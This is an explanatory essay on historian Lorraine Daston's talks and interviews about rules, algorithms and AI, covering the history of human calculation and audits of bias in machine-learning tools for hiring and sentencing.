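# Lorraine Daston on algorithms, rules and artificial intelligence: her talks and interviews

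## Who is Lorraine Daston, and what does she mean by a rule?

Lorraine Daston is an American-born historian of science who works in Berlin and Chicago. She studies the history of rationality, especially the formal kind that relies on numbers, formulas and rules. Her first book, *Classical Probability in the Enlightenment* (1988), covered the beginnings of probability theory. *Objectivity* (2007), which she wrote with Peter Galison, traced how nineteenth-century scientists began to guard against their own wishes and opinions. Most of her public remarks on algorithms and artificial intelligence (AI) grew out of her research for *Rules: A Short History of What We Live By* (2022). She was a founding director of the Max Planck Institute for the History of Science in Berlin from 1995 until she retired from the post in 2019, and she still teaches as a visiting professor in the University of Chicago's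 Committee on Social Thought. In September 2024 she won the Balzan Prize for the history of modern and contemporary science. According to the Max Planck Society's *Balzan Prize 2024 for Lorraine Daston* (2024), the jury praised the "extent, originality and variety of her work".

Daston has given two accounts of how the book on rules began. In *An interview with Lorraine Daston*, she told Gross that it grew out of a group project on Cold War rationality, the mid-twentieth-century view that core forms of reasoning can be reduced to algorithms. In *Rules with Lorraine Daston*, an episode of the Prindle Institute for Ethics' podcast *Examining Ethics*, she started with a beach on the Baltic. Each numbered entrance had its own rules about dogs and bathing suits, and she was struck that most people obeyed them. She began to wonder when a society decides that it needs such rules, and what it leaves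 to people's discretion. An early version of the material became her 2014 Lawrence Stone Lectures at Princeton. The book covers only the Western tradition because that is the one she considers herself competent to write about.

### Three old meanings of "rule"

The Greek word *kanon*, which means a rule, comes from a Semitic name for the giant cane, a very straight plant that grows around the Mediterranean and in parts of Asia. People in the ancient Middle East made measuring rods and balances from the cane. As Daston told the Prindle Institute for Ethics, the word also took on a figurative sense. A rule in this sense helps a person keep a life in order, the way a straight rod helps a builder align two walls.

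Daston sorts the later uses of the word "rule" into three groups. In the first, a rule is a tool for measuring or calculating. This group includes the modern algorithm, though for a long time "algorithm" meant only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. Daston uses it for any step-by-step rule that a person or a machine can carry out mechanically. In the second group, a rule is a law, such as the Ten Commandments or the second law of thermodynamics, and is usually much more general than the rule on a beach sign.

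In the third meaning, which modern readers no longer expect, a rule is a model, an example or pattern that people imitate without copying it exactly. Colin Burrow, reviewing the book in the London Review of Books, gives the example of a statue of a spear-bearer by the Greek sculptor Polykleitos. Pliny the Elder called it a canon because later artists could use it as a guide to the human figure while working in another stone or giving the man curlier hair. A person could also be a rule. In the Sydney Review of Books' *Critique of Pure Mindlessness*, Nicholas Heron cites the entry on "rule" in the eighteenth-century French *Encyclopédie*, which offered the life of Christ as the rule or model for Christians.

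Daston argues that this third meaning dominated until the end of the eighteenth century. As part of her evidence, she reports in the book's opening section, *Clues to a Hidden History*, that early dictionaries of the European vernaculars listed algorithms third or fourth among the definitions of "rule", if at all. The most comprehensive mathematical encyclopedia of the nineteenth century, a German work in seven volumes, had no entry for "algorithm". Within a few decades mathematicians had made algorithms central to their idea of proof, and by the middle of the twentieth century algorithms were running computers.

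Burrow thinks Daston overstates the loss of the older meaning. He points out that people still speak of role models, and that economists often treat a mathematical model as a rough guide and revise it when new data come in. Daston calls the meaning extinct in the book, but in conversation she says that it survives in practice. She opens her summary of *Rules* for the Next Big Idea Club, a book-recommendation service, by claiming that people learn rules mainly by following models. A visitor to a restaurant in a foreign city watches whether the locals wait to be seated, drivers match their speed to the cars around them as well as to the sign, and pupils learn to solve word problems in mathematics by working through examples. So she and Burrow disagree less about what people do than about whether people still think of it as following a rule.

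### Thick and thin rules

Daston's other main distinction, between thick and thin rules, applies across these three meanings. A thick rule comes with examples, caveats and exceptions, because whoever wrote it expected users to meet unforeseen cases and adapt the rule to them. A thin rule is short and imperative and leaves no room for exceptions. It suits a world that is "predictable and uniform", as she put it in the unSILOed Podcast's *Episode 338*.

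A modern chess rule book gives only the bishop's move, which is diagonal. Daston writes in her summary that rule books from several centuries ago also advised players that the bishop is worth more than the knight, but that they should be ready to give up a bishop for an opponent's knight if the opponent seemed attached to it. Anyone who learned from the older books learned the move together with some of the situations in which it might be better to depart from the usual advice.

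Her favourite recent example is the greeting, a thin rule that became thick within weeks during the pandemic. Before 2020, each culture had a fairly fixed way of greeting people. Americans shook hands or hugged, the French kissed on the cheek, the Swiss kissed three times, and Indians bowed and said "namaste". The pandemic made the usual gestures risky, and people had to choose, in her words "almost hour by hour", between a wave from a distance, an elbow bump, a fist bump and a kiss blown from behind a mask.

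The example is a little looser than the scheme in the book, where "thick" and "thin" describe how somebody formulates a rule, "flexible" and "rigid" describe how people apply it, and "general" and "specific" describe how much it covers. When greetings changed in March 2020, the application changed first, and nobody wrote a longer rule. Daston treats all three pairs as scales and says that they often overlap, with models tending to be thick and flexible and algorithms thin and rigid. But one of her chapters describes algorithms that people once wrote out thickly and applied flexibly.

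Detail alone does not make a rule thick, because a rule can run to many pages and still give its user no help with an unforeseen case. For nearly five hundred years European cities issued detailed rules on dress, banning beaked shoes one year and fur trim another, and tailors responded by inventing fashions the rules didn't mention. Daston sees the same contest today between legislators who close tax loopholes and accountants who find new ones.

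### Islands of stability

Daston first planned a fairly conventional story, in which the thick rules of an uncertain premodern world gave way, step by step, to the thin rules of modernity. In *What Are Rules For?*, an interview for *The Nation*, she told Desai-Geller that it was a story historians can "mutter in their sleep". Then, during the pandemic, airlines grounded their planes, ships could not dock, and the rules of ordinary life collapsed within about a week. She concluded that societies achieve the stability thin rules depend on now and then, in particular places, through technical infrastructure and political will. She calls these places islands of stability, and thinks that they could appear in any period, not just the modern one, and that an unforeseen event can swamp any of them.

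In the published book, Daston still describes a rough movement over the centuries from an unpredictable world towards a more predictable one, but she denies that any "inexorable dynamic of modernity" drives it. War, revolution or natural disaster can push a society back towards thick rules in any century.

She also adds a third ingredient to infrastructure and political will, which is norms that people have internalized. Medieval Venice had plenty of political will to enforce its dress laws. It freed slaves who informed on a master or mistress for wearing forbidden clothes, and it set up a "mouth in the wall" for anonymous denunciations, but the laws never took hold. The German ban on smoking in subway stations was more successful. At first, signs only urged passengers not to smoke. Later signs mentioned fines, which nobody collected, and enforcement came last. Daston had thought this was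 dithering. After the "rule vertigo" of the pandemic, when governments changed rules faster than people could get used to them, she decided that the slow approach had been wise because it let the habit form before anyone was penalized.

Daston considers algorithms the thinnest rules of all. Thick rules help people create some order in a disorderly world, while thin rules work only where order already exists. Someone has to build and maintain that order, and the work is easy to overlook while it succeeds. The pandemic is good evidence that such order can fail quickly, but weaker evidence of how often it will fail, which is what people who rely on thin rules would most like to know.

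Daston also argues that no rule is ever quite as thin as it seems. The New Books Network's notes for her episode of the podcast *Recall This Book* compare the settings in which thin rules arise to protected habitats, and give the history of sidewalks as an example. In her interviews she gives two more reasons. First, every rule comes out of a particular time and place, even when its wording is universal. British officials who took rules made for Victorian London to India were soon adjusting them constantly, which brought them back to thick rules. Second, even a plain rule needs interpretation. According to Zukunft Denken's *Rules* (2025), the notes to a podcast conversation with Alexander Schatten, she argued that adding rules for interpretation doesn't solve the problem, because those rules need interpreting too, and so on without end.

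### An outside view of the book

*Rules and Rivals* (Jansen, 2024) reviews Daston's book for a communication journal. Sue Curry Jansen sees the disappearance of the rule as model as the book's unifying theme. Her main example of a thick rule is the Rule of Saint Benedict, the sixth-century code for monasteries, which regulates nearly every part of the monks' day but also relies on an abbot to set an example and decide when to grant an exception. Jansen identifies two causes of the shift from thick rules to algorithms, their opposite extreme: the division of calculation into small, cheap steps from the late eighteenth century on, and a growing distrust of discretion as people lost faith in public institutions and in one another. Daston offers no cure, Jansen notes, but recommends a fresh look at models and warns against retreating into intuition that nobody can examine.

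Jansen admires the book and has few reservations. She is puzzled that Daston mentions censorship only briefly, in a discussion of Jesuit moral reasoning. Censors' rules would have made a good test, since Jansen thinks they are often among the thickest, and censors in authoritarian states suppress whatever is in doubt. The omission matters because a thick rule leaves room for judgment, and the person judging may be a censor. Jansen also notes that Daston says little directly about economics. She suggests that the book can be read as a critique of capitalism and technocracy, but says this reading is her own.

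### The talks and interviews, 2019 to 2025

Daston made her fullest remarks on AI before OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022. The series begins with a public lecture she gave in New York on 5 February 2019 as the first fellow of the Social Science Research Council (SSRC). The lecture, "Mechanical Rules before Machines", was about the long coexistence of the algorithm and the model. The programme from Roosevelt House, the venue, lists responses by Helen Nissenbaum, a professor of information science, and Frank Pasquale, a professor of law. The interview with Gross followed. Phenomenal World's *rules* index dates it to 29 January 2020, but Gross refers to a lecture "this past winter", which suggests that they spoke in 2019. Several of Daston's answers are about the human labour behind AI and about machine learning, which builds programs by fitting them to many examples.

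She discussed AI at greatest length in The Good Robot's *The Exorcism of Emotion in Rational Science (and AI) with Lorraine Daston*, a podcast episode on science, gender and technology. AIhub's *The Good Robot Podcast* (2022) announced the episode on 17 November 2022, about two weeks before ChatGPT appeared. The transcript has no recording date, but Daston mentions that a granddaughter is staying for the summer, so the conversation probably took place some months before the announcement.

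Other undated appearances are harder to place. In the *Examining Ethics* episode, Daston describes the protests in Iran over the hijab as ongoing, so it was probably recorded in late 2022, either before or after ChatGPT's release. AI barely comes up in it. *Recall This Book* introduced *Rules* as just out, so that episode probably also dates from 2022. The summary for the Next Big Idea Club also calls the book new, and has a few lines on machine learning under its last heading. The *Nation* interview must be later, because Daston refers to "late 2022" as past. Its only answer on machine learning comes at the end. The unSILOed episode discusses the published book, so it dates from 2022 or later, but its notes don't narrow the date further.

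From 2023 on, the dates are firmer and AI is seldom the announced subject. On 28 March 2023 she gave an online book talk for the University of Notre Dame, listed as *Life in Pixels Series ft. Lorraine Daston* (2023). That August her old institute announced *Lorraine Daston* (2023), a conversation on the television programme *Sternstunde Philosophie* that ranged from gravity to pandemic regulations. In February 2024 it announced *Keine Kultur ohne Regeln* (2024), an interview with the *Neue Zürcher Zeitung* about rules in everyday culture. The exception is the Max Planck Institute for the History of Science's *Rules and Algorithms* (2024), a 50-minute online conversation with Audrey Borowski on 7 June 2024 that especially emphasised algorithms and the alternatives to them. The podcast with Schatten, from 14 July 2025, runs for an hour. Its detailed notes mention algorithms only in passing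 and list no discussion of AI.

You On AI's *Lorraine Daston — On AI*, which readers may come across, is a machine-written simulation that Daston neither wrote nor endorsed. It is not part of this series.

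## How did calculation become work for machines, and what does she draw from that for AI?

Daston bases much of what she says about AI on a history of arithmetic, which she told to Gross in the interview published in 2020 and again to Desai-Geller in 2023. The history begins when calculation was still hard intellectual work. Johannes Kepler, the early seventeenth-century astronomer, complained endlessly about his calculations and made many mistakes, but he never doubted that they were part of an astronomer's job. Large observatories later broke the work into steps so that astronomers could hand most of it to lower-paid workers.

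In the Gross interview, those people are schoolboys working from forms at Greenwich in the eighteenth century. Daston had given a fuller account in a lecture, *Calculation and the Division of Labor, 1750-1950* (2017), where she places the boys later and says the eighteenth-century forms went to adults working at home. Nevil Maskelyne, the Astronomer Royal, paid a network of "computers" (the word meant people until the mid-twentieth century) to calculate tables for the *Nautical Almanac*, a navigation handbook. He gave them printed forms that listed which of fourteen books of tables to consult at each step. The lecture's boy computer is Edwin Dunkin, who started at Greenwich in 1838, aged seventeen, and spent his first day filling in a huge book of forms from eight in the morning until eight at night. Even his job was not factory work, since he also took his turn observing at night and later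 became president of the Royal Astronomical Society.

### Making a table by addition

The calculation project most like a factory was in France in the 1790s. The engineer Gaspard de Prony had to produce enormous tables of logarithms, which let people multiply large numbers by adding. He had read Adam Smith on the division of labour in a pin factory and decided to divide the work of calculating logarithms in the same way. He used the method of differences, which turns a hard calculation into a long series of easy ones.

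The English mathematician Charles Babbage later used the formula x² + x + 41 to demonstrate a small calculating engine, and it shows the method well:

| x | x² + x + 41 | Step to the next value (first difference) | Change in the step (second difference) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 41 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 43 | 4 | 2 |
| 2 | 47 | 6 | 2 |
| 3 | 53 | 8 | |
| 4 | 61 | | |

The second difference is always 2. To find the value for x = 5, a worker adds 2 to the last step, 8, to get 10, then adds 10 to 61 to get 71. The next value is 71 + 12 = 83. The worker can do this without squaring anything or knowing the formula.

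The differences between successive logarithms never become exactly constant, but over a short stretch the higher differences change so little that a table-maker can treat one of them as fixed. According to Roegel's (2011) specialist history of the project, *The great logarithmic and trigonometric tables of the French Cadastre*, Prony had skilled calculators work out every two-hundredth logarithm directly for the numbers from 10,000 to 200,000, together with its first six differences. Other workers filled the gaps by adding and subtracting. An error of one unit in a second difference grows to 19,900 units in the logarithm after 200 steps, so the differences needed more decimal places than the logarithms themselves.

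Prony split his staff into three groups. A few mathematicians, including Adrien-Marie Legendre, chose the formulas. The second group, skilled calculators, turned these into starting numbers and checked the results. Workers in the third and largest group each did about a thousand additions and subtractions a day. Two sets of workers did everything separately so that the calculators could compare their results.

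Daston's spoken versions of this story contain some slips. She told Gross that the project recalculated logarithms "on a base-10 system", and told Desai-Geller that the new system replaced an ancient Mesopotamian one of base 12. But Henry Briggs and Adriaan Vlacq had computed base-10 logarithms in the seventeenth century, as Roegel (2016) notes in *A reconstruction of Bauschinger and Peters's eight-place table of logarithms*. The decimal division of angles was new. The metric reformers divided the right angle into 100 parts instead of 90 degrees, and the old system divided each degree into sixtieths, not twelfths.

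In *The Nation* she also says, as fact, that Prony recruited unemployed servants from aristocratic households, though she told Gross that the story of the cooks and hairdressers was a legend. Roegel thinks there may have been two or three hairdressers. Prony put the third group at sixty to eighty people, and many years later at 150 to 200, but the salary lists suggest that no more than 20 or 25 computers worked on the tables at one time. Nearly all of them did the same operation, unlike Smith's pin-makers, who each did a different one. But Prony did separate the people who planned the calculation from the people who carried it out, which is the part of the story that Daston's argument needs.

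### What Babbage concluded

Prony noticed that the sheets with the fewest errors came from the workers with "the most limited intelligence", and according to Daston, Babbage repeatedly quoted the remark. Her best-known version of his conclusion is "If people this stupid can do this computation, a machine can do it." *The Nation* printed it in quotation marks, but it is her paraphrase. In his 1832 book on manufactures, Babbage wrote that the work of the third group "may almost be termed mechanical".

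He had already made the practical case in an 1822 open letter, *Babbage's Letter to Sir Humphry Davy*. He wrote that if the skilled calculators gave their starting numbers to an engine instead of to the third group, the project would need twelve calculators instead of ninety-six. He relied on Prony's inflated headcount, so the real saving would have been far smaller.

The letter also complicates Daston's claim that Prony's workers gave Babbage "the germ of the idea of the computer, his analytical engine". The machine in the letter is the earlier Difference Engine, which only adds differences. Babbage also writes that the tedium of repeated arithmetic first gave him the idea, and he brings in Prony only later, to show how much labour an engine could save. Prony's project was certainly Babbage's best argument, but it is less clear that it gave him the idea. Daston was more careful with Gross,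 saying that the insight came from Prony "at least in his telling".

In the 2017 lecture, Daston focuses instead on the skilled calculators, who wrote the algorithms by breaking a difficult formula into thousands of steps that anyone could follow. She calls this skill "analytical intelligence" and sees it as a rehearsal for computer programming.

### "Mechanical" before there were machines

Prony called his workers' methods "purely mechanical", though they used nothing more complicated than a quill pen. Daston explains this through the history of the word "mechanical". In ancient Rome it referred to simple machines such as levers and pulleys. By the Middle Ages it also covered practical work like farming and cooking, which ranked below the liberal arts of the university, and by Shakespeare's time it could describe the workers, as in the "rude mechanicals" of *A Midsummer Night's Dream*. In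 the eighteenth century a "merely mechanical" rule was one that took no thought to apply. So when Babbage proposed a machine, people already regarded the work as suitable for one.

Reliable calculating machines took much longer to appear. Blaise Pascal built a calculating machine in the seventeenth century but advised users to check its results by hand. The first commercially successful model, the Arithmometer, dates from 1820, but its makers had sold only about 500 by 1865. It spread in the 1870s, mainly among insurance companies, and the Prudential kept a workshop for repairing broken machines. Daston told Gross that from about then, calculation was mechanical both because machines took part in it and because employers thought of the people doing it as mechanical.

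Increasingly, those people were women. Observatory directors recruited some of the first women with college degrees at half a man's wages and, Daston says, "blithely" wrote that the women were also twice as conscientious. Few other jobs would have used their education. Dorothea Klumpke, the first woman to earn a doctorate in astronomy from the Sorbonne, ran the team of computers at the Paris Observatory.

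Calculation still took mental effort after the machines arrived, as the *Nautical Almanac* staff found when they mechanized around 1930. Before, the superintendent could ask one man to calculate the Moon's transits and receive the finished copy four or five months later. With machines, he had to divide the job among six or seven people and write 100 to 120 sets of instructions. Planning was 20 to 30 per cent of the work. The new methods were still at least a fifth cheaper, mainly because the people operating the machines earned less. Their work was exhausting because they could not let their attention drift. At one French railway, even a manager obsessed with efficiency thought that punch-card operators could do no more than six and a half hours a day, for fourteen days in a row each month.

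In the lecture, Daston concludes that only hindsight puts calculating machines and AI in the same story, though the interviews encourage reading this history as the early history of AI. Calculating machines made calculation seem less intelligent without making machines seem more intelligent. People who could multiply large numbers in their heads had once seemed like future mathematicians, but by the late nineteenth century they were vaudeville acts. People had to come to see intelligence itself as a kind of calculation before anyone could take machine intelligence seriously.

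### The algorithm as a standard of reason

Part of that change came with the Cold War. Eighteenth-century mathematicians had hoped that probability theory would capture how sensible people reason, and they corrected the theory when it didn't. By the 1970s, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman were instead measuring human judgment against probability theory and treating the differences as human errors.

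Daston told Desai-Geller that the nuclear standoff favoured very rigid rules. A threat to retaliate deters an opponent only if the opponent knows what will follow each move and believes that nobody will hesitate. The rule therefore has to work like an algorithm, transparent, predictable and automatic once triggered, with no room for second thoughts. The group project behind this argument produced a co-written book, *How Reason Almost Lost Its Mind* (2013). Rob Lucas writes in *From Thick to Thin*, his 2024 review of *Rules* for the New Left Review, that the 2013 book follows attempts to redefine rationality in formal and mechanical terms across American economics, political science, psychology and sociology.

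Deterrence explains why strategists would want such rules better than it explains why psychologists did. Money is part of the reason. *An introduction to the history of AI*, the opening essay of an issue of *BJHS Themes*, points out that the American defence establishment paid for much of the early research in both AI and the social sciences, but it adds that some of the links between the two fields were older than the Cold War.

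### The people behind AI

When Gross asked about the hidden labour in modern AI, Daston divided the people "behind the curtain" into two groups. One group works out how to split a complicated task into the smallest possible steps, as Prony's skilled calculators did. The other corrects the system's mistakes, like the Facebook moderators who remove objectionable posts that the company's algorithms have missed. She doesn't think the second kind of work is new either, because the *Nautical Almanac* always needed people to check and proofread its figures. Histories of calculation tend to leave these people out. She accepts that these histories rightly celebrate technical progress, but says that the results have always depended on "high-level judgment", often from people near the bottom of the hierarchy.

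Gross thought the real successors of the human computers were a different group, the low-paid workers, often in the Global South, who tag images so that computer-vision programs can learn from them. Daston talked about the moderators in her reply and did not say where the taggers belong.

They fit neither of her groups well. Her first group suits an older kind of AI, the expert system, for which programmers wrote out human knowledge as "if–then" rules. In machine learning, nobody writes out the steps for recognizing a face. A tagger supplies the right answer for one picture, and training finds a pattern that connects many pictures with their answers. Prony's human computers carried out a procedure that somebody else had worked out, whereas taggers provide the material from which a machine derives one. Engineers still write the training program step by step, and companies can still divide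 the tagging as finely as Prony divided his sums. So the parallel holds for how the work is organized and paid, but not for what the workers contribute.

The *BJHS Themes* essay agrees with Daston's broader point that people keep doing essential work that outsiders don't see. Its examples include creating and labelling data, moderating content, mining minerals and maintaining infrastructure, and it argues that automation tends to redistribute human labour more than replace it. Both accounts are qualitative, and Daston's dates from before ChatGPT. Judging how far the parallel holds for the AI of 2026 would require knowing how many people do this work, what they earn, and whether better models need fewer of them. Prony's project shows why payroll records would help, since his put the workforce at about a third of the number he gave.

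### Lucas's objections

Lucas admires Daston's scholarship, especially her archival work on the *Nautical Almanac*, but he doubts that "rules" is a single subject. He argues that the book groups computer programs, dress laws and theories of sovereignty mostly because the words for them share an ancient root, which doesn't show that the things themselves are connected. Daston has not answered him directly, and both interviews came before his review. In *The Nation*, she found it hard to imagine any form of social control that could not be expressed as a rule, and suggested that "culture is rules". This seems to strengthen his objection, because a category that broad can include almost anything.

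Lucas's second objection is to Daston's claim that the rule as model faded. He replies that she overlooks the later history of models in mathematics, physics, economics and computing, up to the large language model. He suggests that the move from hand-written rules to machine learning could count, in her terms, as a move from thin and rigid rules to thick and flexible ones. He concedes that a language model is very different from the premodern kind of model.

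Daston told Desai-Geller that a machine-learning algorithm is trained on hundreds of thousands of examples, so she knows that examples have come back, but she did not say whether that makes the result any thicker. The system learns from examples, as an apprentice does, which suggests that it does. But once trained, it runs as a long series of fixed arithmetic operations, the kind of uniform execution she calls thin. Lucas is right that the book needed to deal with this, because a reader in the 2020s will think of it at once.

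He also asks why governments organized calculation so much like manufacturers organized production. Prony, Babbage and the staff of the *Nautical Almanac* all worked for states, and Lucas says that early capitalist firms had very little interest in dividing or mechanizing calculation. Daston's evidence partly answers him. The Admiralty pressed the *Almanac* to cut costs much as an owner would have, and insurance companies were buying calculating machines decades before the *Almanac* did. But saving money can't explain Prony's project, because he remembered being instructed to produce the most imposing monument of calculation ever made. Roegel adds that delays to the metric survey had left Prony's office with spare time.

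Daston had a chance to respond a few months after the review, in a conversation with Audrey Borowski hosted by *The Philosopher*. The summary from the Max Planck Institute for the History of Science mentions neither Lucas nor language models.

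## Why does she distrust machine learning when the future differs from the past?

Daston made her main argument about machine learning on the podcast The Good Robot in 2022 and repeated it more briefly in *The Nation* in 2023. A machine-learning program learns only from past examples. When the world changes, the patterns it found no longer fit, but the program keeps producing results suited to the old world. Her examples of such changes on the podcast were a pandemic and the entry of women into the workforce. Engineers use the term "distribution shift" for a difference between the data a model learned from and the cases it is later used on.

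She also argues that past data record an old social order, so a program that projects them forward tends to keep that order in place. The Good Robot quotes her as saying that there is "something intrinsically conservative about machine learning", which puts people at a disadvantage if they did badly under the old arrangements. She doesn't think anyone intends this. She compares it to a case that involves no algorithm, a university department that holds its regular colloquium at 6 pm. Whoever picked the hour assumed that somebody else would be at home putting the children to bed.

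When Desai-Geller asked her about biased algorithms, Daston cautioned that she is "not a computer programmer". She then distinguished two flaws. If a facial-recognition program has learned only from white, male, European faces, its developers can correct the problem by collecting a more representative set of faces. On the podcast, she had said that companies often don't, because representative data cost more. The second flaw is that even perfectly representative data come from the past. She compared this to economic models that fit old data very well but forecast badly. "This is a built-in problem, and I don't see how to overcome it," she said.

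In the interview published in 2020, she had told Gross that machine learning is "an extreme case of a very human predicament", because people can also generalize only from past experience. She added that even deep intuitions about justice had changed dramatically in her lifetime. This makes her later argument harder to use as a contrast between people and machines. If both learn from the past, what matters in practice is how soon each adjusts to a change. Daston is right that nobody can collect data from the future, but the harm this does depends a good deal on how developers maintain a program. One that they retrain every month will lag by about a month, while one that they never retrain will not adjust at all.

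### Hiring

Controlled studies have found that recruiters react to clues about race and gender in a résumé. Developers can program software to ignore those clues, and in her hiring example Daston thought this might be easier than retraining a company's human-resources staff. But software that learns from the company's past hiring may favour people like the ones already there. Amazon had such a tool, and it marked down résumés that mentioned women's teams.

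Li, Raymond and Bergman (2024), in *Hiring as Exploration*, tested almost exactly this worry, using applications to a Fortune 500 firm for jobs in consulting, financial analysis and data science. Their first model, a conventional one, estimated from past outcomes how likely each applicant was to be hired if interviewed, and chose those with the highest estimates. Black and Hispanic applicants made up 4.2 per cent of those it chose for interview, compared with 9.4 per cent of those chosen by the firm's own recruiters.

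The second model gave extra credit for uncertainty, so if two applicants had the same estimate, it ranked the one with the less certain estimate higher. It then learned from the result. Under this model the Black and Hispanic share rose to 24.3 per cent. The share was still higher than the recruiters' when the researchers hid race, ethnicity and gender from the model. Both models also seemed to choose better than the recruiters did. The researchers estimated that the firm would have hired 32 per cent of the first model's choices and 27 per cent of the second's, compared with 10 per cent of the recruiters'.

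The first model behaved as Daston would expect. The second partly addresses the flaw she called built-in, because a program can search for cases that its past data don't cover. But Li and colleagues ran the test on old applications, and could update the models only with people the firm had interviewed. They also measured success mainly by whether the firm hired someone, so any bias among the interviewers would carry over.

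Large language models are a different case, because they learn from a vast body of text and their developers then train them further to behave in certain ways. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, tested fourteen of them on screening applicants for real entry-level vacancies in the United States. Each model assessed 24,024 pairs of profiles that were identical except for a distinctively Black or distinctively White name. The only model from 2023, GPT-3.5-turbo, accepted profiles with White names more often, by 2.12 percentage points, a wider gap than the 1.6 points economists found when they sent fictitious applications to large American employers. Of the thirteen later models, nine favoured Black names, by up to 3.01 points, and four showed no clear gap.

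Gao and colleagues suspect that the developers' later training caused the reversal, though they did not test this. If they are right, the reversal supports Daston's remark that software may be easier to correct than recruiters, but it also shows that developers can overcorrect.

A second audit, Vohra and Ravikiran's *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026), found even less. They sent 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage to five current models, again changing only the names. None of their 36 planned comparisons showed a demographic gap after they corrected for multiple comparisons. Being first on the list helped a candidate about as much as any demographic difference they measured.

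The old prejudices can still come back under other conditions. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) covers six models that anyone can download. They scored women lower when a job advert used assertive language, and non-White candidates lower when it contained coded hints of exclusion. The researchers stated each candidate's group outright, and this label was the main cause of the gaps. The other two audits relied on names instead. Together, the three audits suggest that "intrinsically conservative" is too strong a description of language models. Their bias depends on what developers do after the first round of training and on how an employer words the request.

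None of this shows that the products already on the market are free of discrimination. In June 2026 a federal judge in California ruled that Workday, whose screening software most large American companies use, must face claims that it discriminated against Black applicants, women and older workers.

### Sentencing

Daston's other example is criminal sentencing. She told The Good Robot that some American courts entrust it to algorithms, and that these reproduce racial bias because they learn from past decisions. In fact, the courts mostly use risk scores to inform a judge, who still decides. The tools usually predict whether a person will be arrested again, and developers fit them to records of earlier defendants' arrests, not to judges' sentences.

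Such tools are much older than machine learning. In *The Long History of Algorithmic Fairness*, a companion essay to Daston's interview with Gross, Ochigame (2020) traces them to Chicago sociologists who proposed statistical methods for parole decisions in Illinois in the 1920s and 1930s. The approach spread nationwide only in the 1980s. In *Eugenic Criminology and the Birth of Predictive Algorithms in Criminal Justice*, Stevenson and Cox (2026) argue that the founders of these methods believed an inferior class of people, tainted from birth, committed most crime.

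These corrections weaken Daston's example more than her argument. An arrest is also a police officer's decision, so a tool trained on arrests can still reflect the habits of past policing.

The best-known dispute about these tools concerns COMPAS, a commercial risk score. In 2016 the newsroom ProPublica compared defendants' scores with their later arrests in Broward County, Florida. Among people who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as White defendants to have been labeled higher risk. The company behind COMPAS replied that a given score meant about the same chance of reoffending for both groups. Both statements were broadly true. Researchers soon proved that an imperfect score cannot be fair in both senses when the groups' rearrest rates differ, so the argument was largely about which kind of fairness matters. *Fairness Is More Than Algorithms* (2025) uses the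 same data, which cover about 10,000 people, to study how soon defendants were rearrested, and cautions that one Florida county may not represent other places.

Much better evidence for Daston's argument comes from Chicago, where the sociologist Robert Sampson and his team followed more than 1,000 children born in different years. As Sampson (2026) writes in *Criminal Risk Assessment and the Character Trap*, those born in the mid-1990s were arrested by age 20 at half the rate of those born in the early to mid-1980s. When the team fitted risk tools to the older group and applied them to the younger one, the tools overpredicted arrests by more than 50 per cent. Crime and policing had changed, and so had the connection between arrest and risk factors such as family poverty.

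The abstract of the underlying study, *Cohort bias in predictive risk assessments of future criminal justice system involvement* (2023), reports the same error for every kind of model tested and within every racial group, so a racially balanced sample would not have prevented it. The study thus provides a measured example of Daston's distinction between the two flaws. It also gives some support to her second step. Arrests fell most among the most disadvantaged, poor Black youths in particular, so a tool that missed the change would probably have wronged them the most.

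The 50 per cent error rate is for tools the team built for research, not for any tool that a court uses. But Sampson notes that New York City relied on pretrial tools that had not changed for nearly two decades. He recommends updating such tools, but says the models must also allow for risk factors whose importance changes over time. He thinks people can also rely too much on an outdated past, since memories of crime waves still shape American policy long after crime has fallen.

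### The toddler and the giraffe

Daston also objects to the goal of making AI resemble people. She said on the podcast that a toddler who has seen about three giraffes will recognize a drawing, a stuffed toy, a cartoon or the animal in the zoo. A machine-learning program needs hundreds of thousands of examples to do the same, so she concluded that it must be using a different process. Science-fiction writers have imagined alien minds for over a century, and in her view AI is the first one people have met. She found it "weirdly inefficient" to train it to imitate a toddler when it could be doing what it does much better than people.

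Her numbers are out of date for AI as people now use it. In 2020, OpenAI's GPT-3 could pick up some new tasks from a few examples, and current models can often learn a new category from two or three. They can do this only because their developers first trained them on more text and images than anyone could take in over a lifetime. A toddler has prior experience too, but only a year or two of it. A fair count includes this earlier experience, and by that count the gap between child and machine is still enormous.

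Mathematics has since provided an example of an intelligence that doesn't work like ours. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 372 AI-written results, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture implies that for many optimization problems, doing even slightly better than the standard approximate methods is as hard as solving the hardest problems in a very large class. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz had worked towards a proof for years. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) published the text messages she sent him as she read the AI's proof. She complained that the paper was nearly impossible to read without AI help, and called its central construction, a new kind of code, "some alien craziness". She also wrote that there was a lot to learn "from the aliens".

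The year brought other surprises. In May an OpenAI model had found a counterexample to Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about distances between points. Quanta Magazine called the result innovative for using ideas from a distant field, though human mathematicians improved on it within weeks. In November Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's models to prove the generalized Riemann hypothesis, with 17.4 million lines of code for a computer proof checker. Aaronson (2026) titled his post on the proof *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, mocking a 2021 nickname for language models that suggests they only repeat what they have read.

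These models learned largely from mathematics that people had already written, and they produced new mathematics, so a program that learns from the past can do more than repeat it. If "intrinsically conservative" means incapable of novelty, the description is wrong. But these results don't refute Daston's narrower claim about a world that changes after the training ends, because mathematics doesn't change in that way. A proof step that was valid in 1946 is still valid, whereas the arrest rate in Chicago halved in about a decade.

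### Can AI replace workers?

The only reason Daston could think of for making AI imitate people was that companies want to replace their workers. She called this "not only perfidious, but also doomed". She argued that programs trained on past data handle surprises badly, while people can improvise. The world is full of surprises, in her view, and climate change will bring more of them. On a later podcast, Convoco's *Why are rules a human imperative?*, she said that algorithms "were designed for a one-size-fits-all world", and that people discover every day that they are not that size.

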